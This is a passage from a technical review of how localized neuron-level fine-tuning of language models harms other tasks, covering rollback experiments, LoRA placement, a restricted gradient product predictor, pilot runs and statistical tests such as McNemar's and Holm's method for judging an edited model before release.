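A stronger test is to undo part of the question-answering training and see whether the mathematics score recovers. Ding and colleagues ranked neurons by how active they were in both subjects, how much the question-answering training had changed them, and how far that change opposed the earlier mathematics training. Restoring the top 1.3% to their previous weights recovered 1.35 of the 6.59 lost points, or 20.4%, and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.06. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered the mathematics score by another 0.41 points.

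The test shows that choosing neurons this way works better than choosing them at random, but it doesn't show which of the three properties matters. Ranking by activity alone recovered 16.6% of the loss, while ranking by activity and size of change together recovered 9.6%. These differences are less than half a point of accuracy, and all the results come from a single training run.

A larger rollback of 9.8%, including parts of the attention modules, recovered 57.4% of the loss and lowered the question-answering score by 0.13. Ding and colleagues report a random control only for the smaller rollback, so it is unclear how much of the larger recovery depended on the selection.

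Li, Sen and colleagues tested the link they had found between shared components and harm by freezing the shared components and fine-tuning everything else. For every model and pair of tasks, performance on the second task was better than after ordinary fine-tuning, by between 2.05% and 84.34%. Freezing any components makes an edit smaller, which could itself reduce the harm, so it would help to compare this with freezing an equal number of other components.

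This result raises a concern about localized edits, which do nearly the reverse by training the important components and freezing everything else. If two tasks share their most important neurons, the edit concentrates training where Li, Sen and colleagues found that freezing helped.

Editing neurons that tasks share doesn't always harm the other tasks, at least when the edit suppresses the neurons instead of training them. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes three models in which suppressing the 0.5% of neurons most important for one task lowered accuracy on that task and left the others largely unaffected. In two of these models, tasks shared at least 5% of the selected neurons.

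#### Harm without opposing gradients

Near-zero agreement between gradients does not make an edit safe, because a gradient describes only the effect of a very small change. Suppose that training changes the weights by δ. If g is the gradient of the mathematics loss before this change, and H is a weighted average of the matrix of second derivatives along the way, then Ding and colleagues write the change in loss as

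g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The second term measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction of the change. When a model has just finished training on mathematics, g is small, and this term can account for most of the harm. In the earlier example, a model trained only on task B has w = 2, where task B's gradient is zero. Tuning it for task A until w = 1.5 still raises task B's error from 0 to 0.25.

Ding and colleagues measured this curvature in the direction of the larger rollback. At the end of mathematics training, it was 4.5 times as high as in a random direction with the same number of units per layer, and 7.4 times as high as in a random direction matched only for the total number of units. By the end of question-answering training, it had become negative in the selected direction. The first measurement fits the idea that the selected neurons are unusually sensitive, but it does not describe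 the curvature along the whole path.

Different sensitivities could also explain harm in only one direction. When Ding and colleagues reversed the order and trained on question answering before mathematics, the question-answering score fell only from 63.31 to 63.00. Training could change every layer in both orders, so one-way harm isn't enough to show that an early-layer edit is to blame.

The evidence from a second model is weak. Training Phi-4-mini-reasoning on question answering lowered its mathematics score from 48.14 to 47.56, a drop that could easily be noise in a single run.

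The most informative rollback test would separately restore two groups of tuned neurons that changed by similar amounts, one that the harmed task uses heavily and one that it hardly uses. If shared use is responsible, restoring the first group should recover much more of the lost score. The gradient of the harmed task's loss on those neurons before the edit would help to distinguish shared use from a conflict in which the two tasks need opposite changes. A gradient near zero would mean that the harmed task depended on the neurons' existing values and did not need them to change in the opposite direction.

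### Architecture, placement and size

The same training data can harm a task in one model and help it in another. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compares two small models that combine attention with a recurrent component, which reads tokens in order and maintains a running summary. Qwen3.5-0.8B places attention and recurrence in separate layers, one after another, while Falcon-H1-0.5B runs them side by side within each block and adds their outputs.

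Borobia and colleagues trained LoRA matrices in six places in each model, using 2,000 examples from each of three datasets. The table shows how GSM8K scores changed after training on general conversations from UltraChat and programming instructions from CodeAlpaca. Unedited, Qwen scored 29.7% and Falcon scored 38.3%.

| Parts trained | Qwen, UltraChat | Qwen, CodeAlpaca | Falcon, UltraChat | Falcon, CodeAlpaca |
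|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | −3.9 | −11.3 | +10.1 | +0.8 |
| Recurrent | −5.5 | −19.5 | +10.5 | −6.3 |
| Feed-forward | −15.2 | −9.4 | +8.6 | −6.3 |
| Attention and feed-forward | −16.0 | −19.9 | +10.9 | −2.0 |
| Recurrent and feed-forward | −13.3 | −7.0 | +9.0 | −3.1 |
| All three | −15.6 | −21.9 | +4.7 | −2.3 |

Training on conversations lowered Qwen's mathematics score by up to 16.0 points and raised Falcon's by up to 10.9. Borobia and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model's components are arranged. In Qwen, a change to a recurrent layer alters the input to every layer after it. In Falcon, the attention and recurrent parts of a block receive the same input, so changing one does not affect the other within that block.

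That is a plausible application of the early-layer argument, but two models are not enough to establish it. The models also differ in size, training data and the share of parameters in each component. Falcon's blocks pass their combined output to the next block, so a change in one block still affects later ones. Falcon also showed negative transfer, with five of the six placements lowering its mathematics score after training on code.

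Comparing placements in Qwen is more useful for someone choosing where to edit, because the model and the training data stay the same. After training on UltraChat, every placement that included the feed-forward network lowered performance by 13 to 16 points, while the other two lowered it by 4 to 6. After training on CodeAlpaca, however, tuning the feed-forward network alone did less harm than tuning attention alone, so the safest placement evidently depends on the training data as well as the model.

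The harm from training several components also can't be predicted by adding up their separate effects. When Borobia and colleagues trained Qwen on GSM8K itself, training only attention raised the score by 10.2 points and training only the feed-forward network raised it by 8.6, but training both lowered it by 14.8. Anyone who combines two successful edits therefore has to test the combination.

Sampling error could explain many of the smaller effects in these experiments, but not the largest. Borobia and colleagues used only 128 to 256 GSM8K questions, which gives each score a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points, and they trained each model once per condition. A learned answer format could also account for part of the changes, since Qwen's scores on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and ARC-Challenge barely moved while its GSM8K score collapsed.

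Isolating the effect of placement in a localized edit requires keeping the model, the training data and the number of tuned weights constant while changing only the location of those weights. Even the comparison of the six LoRA placements doesn't fully isolate placement, because they range from 1.08 million to 10.82 million trained parameters in Qwen.

#### Why a larger model may have less interference

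A model with little capacity may have to use the same neurons for several tasks. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) first analyse this in a simplified network that learns several tasks but can represent only N features. They prove that the best such network keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is a task's frequency multiplied by the feature's contribution to solving it.

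Suppose that 95% of the data come from a common task and 5% from a rare one, and that each task's features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features would learn nothing lasting about the rare task, however much data it saw, while one with room for five would begin to learn it.

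During training, the smaller network responds to examples of the rare task, but updates for the common task then undo the progress. A larger network has already learned the common task well, so that task's gradient is too weak to disrupt the rare task's features.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, inserting examples of an artificial comparison task at regular intervals. They examined the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients for this task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the gradient from ordinary text had an average cosine of 0.10 with the direction for learning the task, with a spread of 0.09. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was almost exactly zero, with a spread of 0.02. A positive cosine alone would help the task slightly, so the harm in the small model presumably comes from the large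 swings between batches. The larger model also retained more of what it had learned until the next examples.

These results concern training from scratch, where the model keeps seeing examples of every task. A localized edit trains only on the target task's data, so nothing corrects damage to other tasks. It also confines all new learning to a few hundred neurons, which could create a shortage of capacity even in a large model, though neither the theory nor the experiments cover this case.

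If limited capacity is the cause, the same edit should do less harm in a larger model from the same family. Tuning more neurons might also reduce the harm, because each one could change less. But if the tasks need opposite changes, that conflict would remain however many neurons were tuned.

### What is known for tuned neurons

None of these causes has direct support from an experiment that tuned only located neurons and then traced the harm. The evidence for opposite demands is a proof about removing heads from a small model, extended to tuning by arithmetic. The early-layer experiment amplified activations without training the model. The evidence for shared neurons comes from training most or all of a model, and the evidence on placement comes from LoRA. The theory and experiments on model size are about training from scratch.

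In the transfer matrices of Huang, Liu and colleagues, tuning located neurons and tuning random neurons caused nearly the same small losses on Emotion. Of the causes above, this result fits widespread harm from changing almost any neuron better than it fits tasks needing opposite changes to the located neurons.

Zeroing the Code25K neurons removed nearly all of Llama2-7B's Emotion score, which is consistent with the two tasks sharing neurons. But a task can depend on a neuron without losing performance when training changes it slightly, and tuning those same neurons lowered the Emotion score hardly more than tuning random ones did.

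The small effect of the Code25K edit on IMDB is the best candidate for harm that comes specifically from tuning the located neurons. If repeated runs confirm it, an easy first test would be to make those neurons' output slightly stronger and slightly weaker in the unedited model, to see whether the two datasets need opposite changes.

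## Predicting harm before the edit is made

An editor who has located the neurons for a dataset A can estimate in three ways how tuning them will affect performance on a second dataset B. Neuron overlap compares the neurons located for the two datasets. The restricted gradient product compares the directions in which the two tasks would change the neurons to be tuned. A pilot edit tunes those neurons briefly and measures performance on B.

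| Predictor | Extra work | Shows direction? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | None, if B's neurons are already located | No | Whether the shared neurons need the same change; neurons that B uses but that fall below the threshold |
| Restricted gradient product | One gradient for each dataset | Yes, for a small edit | Changes later in training; changes in accuracy that the loss does not reflect |
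| Pilot edit | A short training run and a test on B | Yes | Harm that appears after the pilot stops; harm smaller than the sampling error |

If B's neurons haven't been located yet, measuring overlap takes more compute than the gradient product. Huang and colleagues' attribution method needs at least 20 gradient evaluations per answer token, while the gradient product needs one per example.

### Neuron overlap

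GSM8K and Emotion share 40% of their located neurons. In Llama2-7B, the GSM8K edit lowered the Emotion score by 4.1 points, while the Emotion edit raised the GSM8K score by 24 points. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both results. The best single guess would be the midpoint, a gain of about 10 points, which misses each result by about 14 points.

Overlap still has some predictive value. Across the twelve transfer effects for located neurons in Llama2-7B, the correlation between overlap and effect is about 0.55. Huang and colleagues don't report this correlation, which was calculated from their heat maps. It is weaker evidence than twelve independent data points would be, because the effects come from only three edited models and some pairs of datasets appear twice with the same overlap. Some of the effects also have little to do with the located neurons, such as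 the 12-point gains on Code25K that tuning random neurons matched.

A low overlap does not rule out harm. Code25K and Emotion share only 13% of their located neurons, but that is far more than chance would produce. B may also depend on neurons that just missed its threshold. Counting every active neuron would avoid this problem but would probably flag nearly every pair, since tasks share most of their active neurons.

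An editor can make overlap more useful by calculating it separately for each direction. Suppose A has 400 located neurons, B has 100, and they share 80. The edit for A would tune 80% of B's neurons, but the edit for B would tune only 20% of A's. The overlap formula given earlier averages the two and gives 50%.

#### When more overlap goes with more harm

Li, Sen and colleagues found nearly the opposite relation when they fine-tuned whole models. Between dissimilar tasks, more overlap went with a larger performance loss. To measure overlap, they compared each task's 400 highest-scoring connections between components, such as the path from an attention head to a later feed-forward network. They scored each connection by estimating how much the model's preference for the correct answer would change if the connection carried the signal from a corrupted prompt, such as a review with its sentiment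 words masked.

Their results for similar tasks show that overlap alone can't be the cause. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another of the same kind, the score rose in 23 of 24 cases, with overlap that was often as high as between dissimilar tasks. Two results for Qwen2-0.5B on Yelp, a set of reviews to classify by sentiment, make the point well:

| Trained on | Overlap with Yelp | Relative change in Yelp score |
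|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 35.00% | +16.7% |
| Tatoeba (translation) | 35.25% | −71.5% |

Even among dissimilar tasks, the relation between overlap and loss is uncertain. Li, Sen and colleagues report a positive correlation in every model, but the 24 pairs in their table give correlations of about 0.55 in Qwen2-0.5B, 0.25 in Llama-3.2-1B, close to zero in GPT-2 Small and −0.3 in Llama-2-7B. In Llama-2-7B, the pair with the least overlap (3.5%) had the largest change in performance (87.8%). The table lists changes without signs, so the discrepancy might arise because some of them were gains.

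#### What the freezing percentages measure

The experiment that froze the shared components comes closer to testing a cause. Its gains of 2.05% to 84.34% on the second task are relative to that task's score after ordinary fine-tuning on the first task, so they don't show how much of the original loss freezing prevented.

Li, Sen and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B on sentiment classification and tested it on translation. Freezing the shared components made the translation score 77.99% higher than after ordinary training. They do not name the datasets for this result, so it is unclear how much of the original score freezing preserved. If they used SST-2 and KDE4, a set of software translations, ordinary training cut the translation score by 88.2%, and freezing would have left it at only 21.0% of its original value instead of 11.8%. If they used Yelp and KDE4, ordinary training cut the score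 by 39.0%, and freezing would have prevented the entire loss.

The nine cases come from two small models. Li, Sen and colleagues also don't report whether the first task improved as much with the components frozen, so the second task may have benefited partly because the model learned less of the first. Still, the experiment fits the idea that two tasks can interact in the components they share. Predicting whether the interaction will help or harm requires knowing which way each task would change those components.

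### The restricted gradient product

Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two tasks' losses in the unedited model, and let M be the mask that selects the weights to tune. One training step for A changes the weights by

δ = −η M g_A.

If the step is small, the change in B's loss is approximately the gradient of that loss times the change in the weights, summed over all weights:

ΔL_B ≈ g_B · δ = −η Σ_i M_i g_A,i g_B,i = −η R.

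R is the restricted gradient product. Frozen weights contribute nothing to it because the edit does not change them. A small edit for A lowers B's loss when R is positive and raises it when R is negative.

An invented edit tunes four neurons, with one weight each:

| Neuron | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
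| Total | | | −1 |

The two tasks share three neurons, meaning both have nonzero gradients there. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step lowers A's loss by about 0.06 and raises B's by about 0.01. If all of B's gradients had the opposite sign, the tasks would still share these three neurons, but R would be +1 and the edit would help B.

In a real model, each neuron has thousands of weights, so its entry in the last column would be the sum of the products for those weights. Those entries show which neurons account for the predicted harm.

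Whole-model gradients can give the wrong prediction for a localized edit. Suppose the products for all the frozen weights add up to +5. The total for the whole model is then +4, which predicts that B's loss will fall by 0.04. That would be reasonable for ordinary fine-tuning, but this edit never changes the weights responsible for the +5. The near-zero similarity that Ding and colleagues found between whole-model gradients is therefore not evidence that a localized edit would be safe.

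#### Why the two directions can differ

For a fixed mask, R is the same in both directions because the order in which g_A and g_B are multiplied doesn't matter. But the edits for A and B normally use different masks. Suppose the edit for B tunes neurons 1, 2 and 3 and a fifth neuron, which was frozen in the edit for A and whose product is +3. R for this edit is −1 + 3 = +2, so the edit lowers A's loss. The edit for A therefore harms B while the edit for B helps A, even though the edits share three of their four neurons.

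GSM8K and Emotion might behave this way, since they don't share most of the neurons located for each. The answer-format explanation discussed earlier could also account for their asymmetry. Calculating R under both masks would show whether the gradients at least have the right signs.

The restricted product also explains why more overlap can accompany gains in one study and losses in another. Tasks that share more neurons can affect each other more. More overlap should therefore bring larger gains if the tasks' gradients mostly agree on the shared neurons, as one might expect for two sentiment datasets, and larger losses if they mostly disagree.

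Calculating R for several random masks of the same size can also show whether the conflict is widespread. If these masks give negative products too, as the random-neuron results on Emotion suggest they might, choosing a different small set of neurons probably won't avoid the conflict.

### Limits of the gradient prediction

The formula assumes a plain gradient step, but most fine-tuning uses Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. Its first step changes every tuned weight with a nonzero gradient by about η, so the predicted change in B's loss becomes

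ΔL_B ≈ −η Σ_i M_i sign(g_A,i) g_B,i.

This can reverse the prediction. Suppose B's gradient on neuron 1 in the example were 2 instead of 1. The restricted product would be 4 − 2 − 1 = +1, which predicts that the edit helps B. The sum that uses only the signs of A's gradients would be 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which predicts harm. The editor can avoid this by taking a few real training steps for A, recording how much each weight changed, and multiplying those changes by g_B.

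Training for many epochs creates a second difficulty, because the gradients change as the weights move. In the small attention model of Nguyen and colleagues, with a = 2, a product calculated when the coefficient w is 3 correctly predicts that training for task A will help task B at first. Once w falls below 2, the same training harms task B, and by w = 0 its error is 4, up from 1 at the start. Recalculating the product at a few points during training would reveal the reversal.

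An edit can still do harm when the product is near zero, because of the curvature term described earlier. High overlap is a useful warning in that case, because it suggests that B depends on the neurons about to change.

An edit can also improve accuracy while making the loss worse. Suppose a test has two questions with two options each. Before an edit, the model gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.90 and 0.45, so it gets one question right. Afterwards, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.52, so it gets both right, but the average loss has risen from 0.45 to 0.58.

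For multiple-choice data, the loss should compare only the answer options with one another. Otherwise, the product might be positive only because training for A teaches the answer format.

The loss can reveal harm that a floor effect hides. For example, the Code25K edit may have lowered the probability that Llama2-7B assigns to correct GSM8K answers while its score stayed at zero, and the gradients could have predicted such a drop.

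### Evidence from studies of gradients

None of the studies discussed here tests whether the restricted gradient product predicts the transfer effects of localized edits. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* attributes interference between tasks to conflicting gradients on shared parameters, but it reports gradient angles between groups of LoRA weights, not between tasks. Its method regroups these weights during training to keep the groups' gradients nearly perpendicular.

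When Llama3-8B learned 15 tasks one after another, this method reduced a measure of forgetting to 8.57, compared with 11.78 for a standard method with several groups of LoRA weights. Without regrouping, it was 9.74. Regrouping accounted for only about 1.2 points of the 3.2-point improvement, less than the full method's standard deviation of 1.75 between runs. The results are consistent with conflicting gradients causing harm, but they don't measure how well those conflicts predict it.

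Even within one task, gradients vary with the wording of the prompt. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) gave Llama3.2-1B the same examples in several wordings and calculated a separate gradient for each wording. The average cosine similarity between the gradients for two wordings was 0.543, and the lowest for any pair was 0.294. At least two wordings had gradients of opposite sign on 57.2% of the trainable parameters.

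That percentage is high partly because of how Sadrieh counts conflicts. If the signs were random, at least two of three wordings would disagree on 75% of the parameters, and more wordings would raise that share. A parameter also counts as conflicting even if its gradients are tiny. The restricted product gives such parameters little weight, which makes it a better predictor than a count of opposing signs.

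If two wordings of the same questions have an average cosine of only 0.54, a cosine of 0.2 between different tasks may indicate more agreement than it appears to. A prediction based on one wording could also be unreliable, so an editor should calculate the gradients with several wordings, including the one in the final test, and treat the prediction as uncertain if the sign of R changes. This matters most for edits to early layers, where Sadrieh found the conflicts concentrated.

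Sadrieh's thesis suggests that opposing signs have practical consequences. In fully fine-tuned models, discarding the contributions that opposed the majority sign nearly halved how much a question's score varied with its wording, with little loss of overall accuracy. Sadrieh did not examine harm to other tasks.

Testing the restricted product against Huang and colleagues' published results would take fairly little computation. Calculating one gradient for each of the five datasets and applying the three masks would give twelve predictions to compare with the measured transfer effects.

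### Pilot runs and transfer maps

A pilot measures the effect directly, so it includes everything the gradient formula leaves out. The remaining questions are how many runs an editor needs and whether results from one model or dataset apply to another.

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, used pilots to choose training data for LoRA. They generated eight types of task from 110 papers on motor control, including definitions, critiques of methods and multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. Each run used 6,000 training examples, divided equally among some of the task types, and tested the model on a type that was absent from the training data. Siboni and Rostami then fitted a linear model:

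accuracy on the tested type = constant + sum of the effects of the types used for training.

The fitted effects form a "transfer map". Each entry is the change in accuracy when one type replaces an average type in the training data. A negative entry does not necessarily mean negative transfer, because the comparison is not with the untuned model.

In the map, transfer between two types can be positive in one direction and negative in the other. In Qwen3-32B, replacing an average type with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.27 points, but replacing an average type with multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.24 points. Critiques had the largest negative effect, lowering accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9.72 points in Qwen3-32B and 9.55 points in Mistral-24B.

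Siboni and Rostami tested the map by recording its predictions before training the models. Each prediction was for the change in accuracy when an equal mixture of all the other types was replaced with the mixture the map favoured. Across eight cases, the average error was 2.31 points, compared with 6.20 for predicting no change. The predicted direction was correct in six cases. In the other two, the map predicted small gains but accuracy fell slightly, by amounts that could be noise.

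On multi-hop questions and critiques, choosing task types with the map gave scores between 3.11 and 9.68 points higher in the two models than choosing task types whose text resembled the tested type, but each comparison used only one run per mixture. Like neuron overlap, text similarity does not indicate whether the effect will be positive or negative.

#### What 24 runs can show

The full map used 94 mixtures for each combination of model and text collection, but maps fitted to 24 random runs were nearly as useful. Siboni and Rostami used each map to choose among mixtures not used to fit it, and compared the choice with the broadest of those mixtures. In Qwen3-32B, the gain over the broadest mixture was 4.83 points with 24 runs and 5.03 with the full map. In Mistral-24B, it was 5.88 points with 24 runs and 5.82 with the full map. The 24 runs took about 22 GPU-hours for Qwen3-32B.

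The maps agreed well across models. The correlation between the Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B maps was 0.88, and maps from four smaller Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.76 to 0.92 with the 32B map. Mixtures chosen from the 32B map beat the equal mixture in 11 of 12 tests on the smaller models, and the average gain across all 12 was 4.44 points. Fitting a new map for each model raised the average gain to 6.53 points, so a pilot on the target model was still worthwhile.

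The results did not carry over to a second collection of texts, abstracts on cancer immunotherapy. Its map correlated with the other two at only 0.28 to 0.55, and the selection made with the full map scored 0.51 points lower than the broadest mixture. The subject may not be the reason, because this collection also had much smaller training sets and only about a tenth as many test questions. Whatever the reason, a map for one dataset may not hold for another with the same kind of task.

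Answer format may also have affected the scores. For open-ended questions, Siboni and Rostami counted an answer as correct if its text was similar enough to a reference answer written by another language model. When they considered only single-sentence answers, the two largest effects remained, but two others vanished or reversed.

#### Fragile datasets

Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, measured transfer against the untuned model, which makes their results easier to compare with those of localized edits. They applied LoRA to nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each run trained on one of four multiple-choice benchmarks in one of 11 languages, and they tested the result on every other combination. They counted a fall of at least one percentage point as harm:

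| Tested on | Average change | Cases with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark, different language | +1.25 | 7.1% |
| Different benchmark, same language | +0.81 | 11.4% |
| Different benchmark and language | +0.78 | 9.5% |

Harm was uncommon in any single test, at a rate of 11.4%. But an editor who tests five other datasets has about a 45% chance of finding harm in at least one of them, if the results are independent.

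The effect depended more on the tested dataset than on the training dataset. When the benchmark changed but the language stayed the same, the tested benchmark accounted for 48.6% of the variation and the training benchmark for 2.0%. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, was the most easily harmed, although training on it helped other benchmarks the most. Scores on Global-MMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge, improved after training on any other benchmark, but training on Global-MMLU barely helped the others.

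TruthfulQA's benefit to other benchmarks may have come partly from a difference in training, since its examples trained the model on the full sequence and the others trained it only on the answer token. But the tested dataset is also important, so an editor can save work in pilots by finding out which datasets are fragile in a given model and including them in the tests for every edit. Emotion may be one of these in Llama2-7B, given the small losses described earlier. An editor should check the list before using it for another model, because Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that models differed considerably in which datasets benefited most from a given source.

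### What to recheck for a localized edit

Both studies used LoRA instead of tuning located neurons. The direction of the effect is the most important thing to recheck. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a subset of their experiments, the effects had a correlation of about 0.83 but the same direction in only about 67% of cases. Many of the disagreements may involve effects close to zero. Even so, if two common ways of training on the same data can disagree this often, neither can replace a pilot that tunes the located neurons.

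Agreement between models also needs checking. Siboni and Rostami could train different models on the same data in much the same way, but someone editing neurons has to locate them again in each model. Even if two models respond similarly to the data, editing them might give different results because their masks select neurons with different roles.

The effect of editing for several datasets together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. The transfer map treats each type of training data as a fixed contribution, but adding a second dataset to a localized edit may also change which neurons the method selects, so the combination needs its own pilot.

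The risk of harm also depends on the size of the edit. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that increasing the rank of the LoRA matrices, and so their number of parameters, steadily increased the rate of harm, while the average gain stopped growing at a rank of 64. Lowering the threshold for located neurons might have a similar effect, because it adds neurons to the mask. If so, a pilot with a small mask would underestimate the risk of an edit with a larger one, so the pilot and the full edit should use the same mask, optimizer and learning rate.

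### An order of use

The cheapest checks are best for deciding where to look more closely, not for approving an edit. A sensible order is:

1. List the datasets that must not get worse, including any that are known to be fragile in this model. Make sure that the unedited model scores well enough on each for a fall to show.
2. If the neurons for these datasets are already located, calculate the overlap in each direction. Give priority to pairs with high overlap, but don't drop a pair because its overlap is low.
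3. Calculate the restricted gradient product using A's mask, several wordings and separate batches of examples. Repeat the calculation with the optimizer's actual first steps and with random masks.
4. Write down the predicted direction for each dataset, then run a pilot edit and the random-neuron control. Test every dataset that must not get worse, whatever the gradients predict.
5. Continue the pilot, with tests at intervals, if the target score is still rising.

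A negative product that keeps its sign across wordings and batches is a good reason to reconsider the mask before running a pilot. If the product is near zero but overlap is high, a pilot is needed because curvature may cause harm that the gradients don't capture. If the pilot contradicts the gradients, the editor should follow the pilot, as long as the difference is larger than the sampling error. With 1,000 test questions and a score near 18%, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 1.7 points, so confirming a fall of one or two points would require more questions or repeated runs.

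## Testing a finished edit before release and repairing it

Releasing an edited model requires stronger evidence than the pilot result that justified finishing the edit. The editor has to show that the intended ability improved and that no other ability fell by more than a limit set in advance.

### The procedure

1. Write down the ability that the edit should change, the related and unrelated datasets, and the largest acceptable loss on each dataset that must not get worse (a protected dataset).
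2. Find two datasets from different sources and two answer formats for each ability. Check that the unedited model scores far enough above chance for a loss to show.
3. Keep separate examples for locating neurons, training, choosing settings such as the number of epochs, and the final test. Hold back some test questions for use after a repair.
4. Run the unedited model twice. Then run the edit, the random-neuron control and full fine-tuning, each with at least five seeds. A seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the examples and, for the control, which neurons to train.
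5. Save every answer. Report every cell of the results, including zeros, with the number of valid answers and the numbers of newly wrong and newly right ones.
6. Apply the decision table at the end of this section.

The limit has to be set before the results are seen, because afterward it is easy to find one that suits them. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model, which stores its weights less precisely, performs as well as the original. None had stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equal. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a limit of 3 points and reports choosing it after seeing the data. One model size clearly met that limit, and two others narrowly missed it, with adjusted p-values of 0.051. All three would probably have met a slightly wider limit. It is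 better to base the limit on how many extra errors are acceptable in the model's intended use. A 3-point limit means accepting up to 30 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions.

Testing with a second answer format helps the editor avoid mistaking a change in wording for a change in ability. In one of Singh's tests, changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from the same model text raised a GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6%. An editor who saves the model's answers can rescore them with another rule without rerunning the model.

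Running the unedited model twice measures the noise in the test. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) reran an unchanged Llama-3.1-8B model in *When LLMs get significantly worse* and found that 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. With different hardware or software, up to 2.8% switched, because small rounding errors can change the generated text. Such switches moved one benchmark score by 0.53 points.

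If full fine-tuning gives the same gain with no more harm, there is little reason to localize the edit. The random-neuron control needs several draws. With only five random sets, a located set that is no better than the others would still score best one time in six.

### Comparing answers to the same questions

The edited and unedited models answer the same questions, so the most useful data are the answers that changed. If b questions became wrong, c became right and N is the total, then

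change = (c − b) / N,

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N.

Two invented tests show almost the same loss with very different certainty:

| Questions | Newly wrong | Newly right | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 60 | 27 | −4.1 | −6.4 to −1.9 |
| 200 | 15 | 7 | −4.0 | −8.6 to +0.6 |

The standard error in the first test is 1.16 points, so the margin of error is 2.3 points (1.96 × 1.16). In the second test the margin is 4.6 points, so the true loss could be large or zero.

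McNemar's test turns the same counts into a p-value. If the edit did no net harm, an answer that changed would be just as likely to have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The probability that at least 60 of 87 changed answers would go from right to wrong is then about 0.0003. For at least 15 of 22, the probability is 0.067, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Kübler and colleagues recommend this one-sided version of the test for detecting damage.

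Treating the two scores as unrelated samples would discard most of this information. If the unedited model had scored 60% in the larger test, that method would give a margin of error of 4.8 points, and the 4.1-point loss would look like noise.

The counts also help interpret a zero in a transfer matrix, which can mean that no answers changed or that many changed in both directions and cancelled out. In a collection of 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models, Singh found 145 with exactly equal scores, but in 128 of these the two models answered different sets of questions correctly.

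### Adding the variation between training runs

The interval above allows for a different sample of questions but not for a different training run. Suppose five runs of the same edit change the score by −4.1, −1.2, −5.9, −2.6 and −6.2 points. Their mean is −4.0 and their standard deviation is 2.1. If s_q is the standard error from the questions, s the standard deviation between runs and K the number of runs, the combined standard error is approximately

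√(s_q² + s²/K) = √(1.16² + 2.14²/5) = 1.5.

The average effect is therefore −4.0 points, plus or minus about 3. More questions would reduce only the first term, so even with unlimited questions, the standard error would be nearly 1 point until the editor trained more models.

The right interval depends on the claim. Someone releasing one trained model can use the paired interval for that model. Supporting the claim that tuning the located neurons does less harm than tuning random ones requires an interval that includes the variation between runs for both kinds of edit. Releasing the best of the five runs is acceptable only if the editor picks it by its score on the examples used to choose settings. Picking the −1.2 run by its test score would make the edit look safer than it is.

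The examples used to locate neurons can also affect the results. Singh compared two compression methods that are each calibrated on a sample of text. Using a different sample reversed their ranking in five of eight comparisons. Some of the five runs should therefore locate the neurons again from different examples.

### Testing many datasets

An edit for each of three datasets, tested on four others, gives twelve transfer effects. If none of the edits did any harm and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be

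1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

Holm's method corrects for multiple comparisons. It multiplies the smallest of twelve p-values by 12, the next smallest by 11, and so on. The loss in the 800-question test would remain significant, since 0.0003 × 12 is about 0.004. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) reports a case in which the correction, with only four comparisons, raised a p-value from 0.035 to 0.104, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

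An editor may instead want a single test of whether the edit harmed anything. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine the datasets:

- The pooled test adds up all newly wrong and newly right answers. It is good at detecting a small loss that affects every dataset, but gains on one can offset losses on another.
- The max-drop test takes the dataset with the strongest sign of harm and simulates how often chance alone would produce one as strong.
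- Fisher's method combines the separate p-values and is a compromise between the other two.

For a localized edit, the max-drop test is the most useful of the three because negative transfer may affect only one dataset. In one compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, the overall score fell by only 0.11 points and the pooled test was not significant (p = 0.21), but the max-drop test gave p = 0.014. Raising an alarm whenever any one of the three tests is significant can increase the false-alarm rate to 15%.

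### No significant loss and an acceptable loss

Failing to detect a loss does not show that the loss is small. The editor also has to compare the interval with the declared limit. In these invented results the limit is 3 points:

| Questions | Newly wrong / newly right | Change | 95% interval | Significant loss? | Loss below 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15 / 7 | −4.0 | −8.6 to +0.6 | No | Not shown |
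| 800 | 60 / 27 | −4.1 | −6.4 to −1.9 | Yes | Not shown |
| 3,000 | 120 / 75 | −1.5 | −2.4 to −0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 800 | 90 / 20 | −8.8 | −11.2 to −6.3 | Yes | No |

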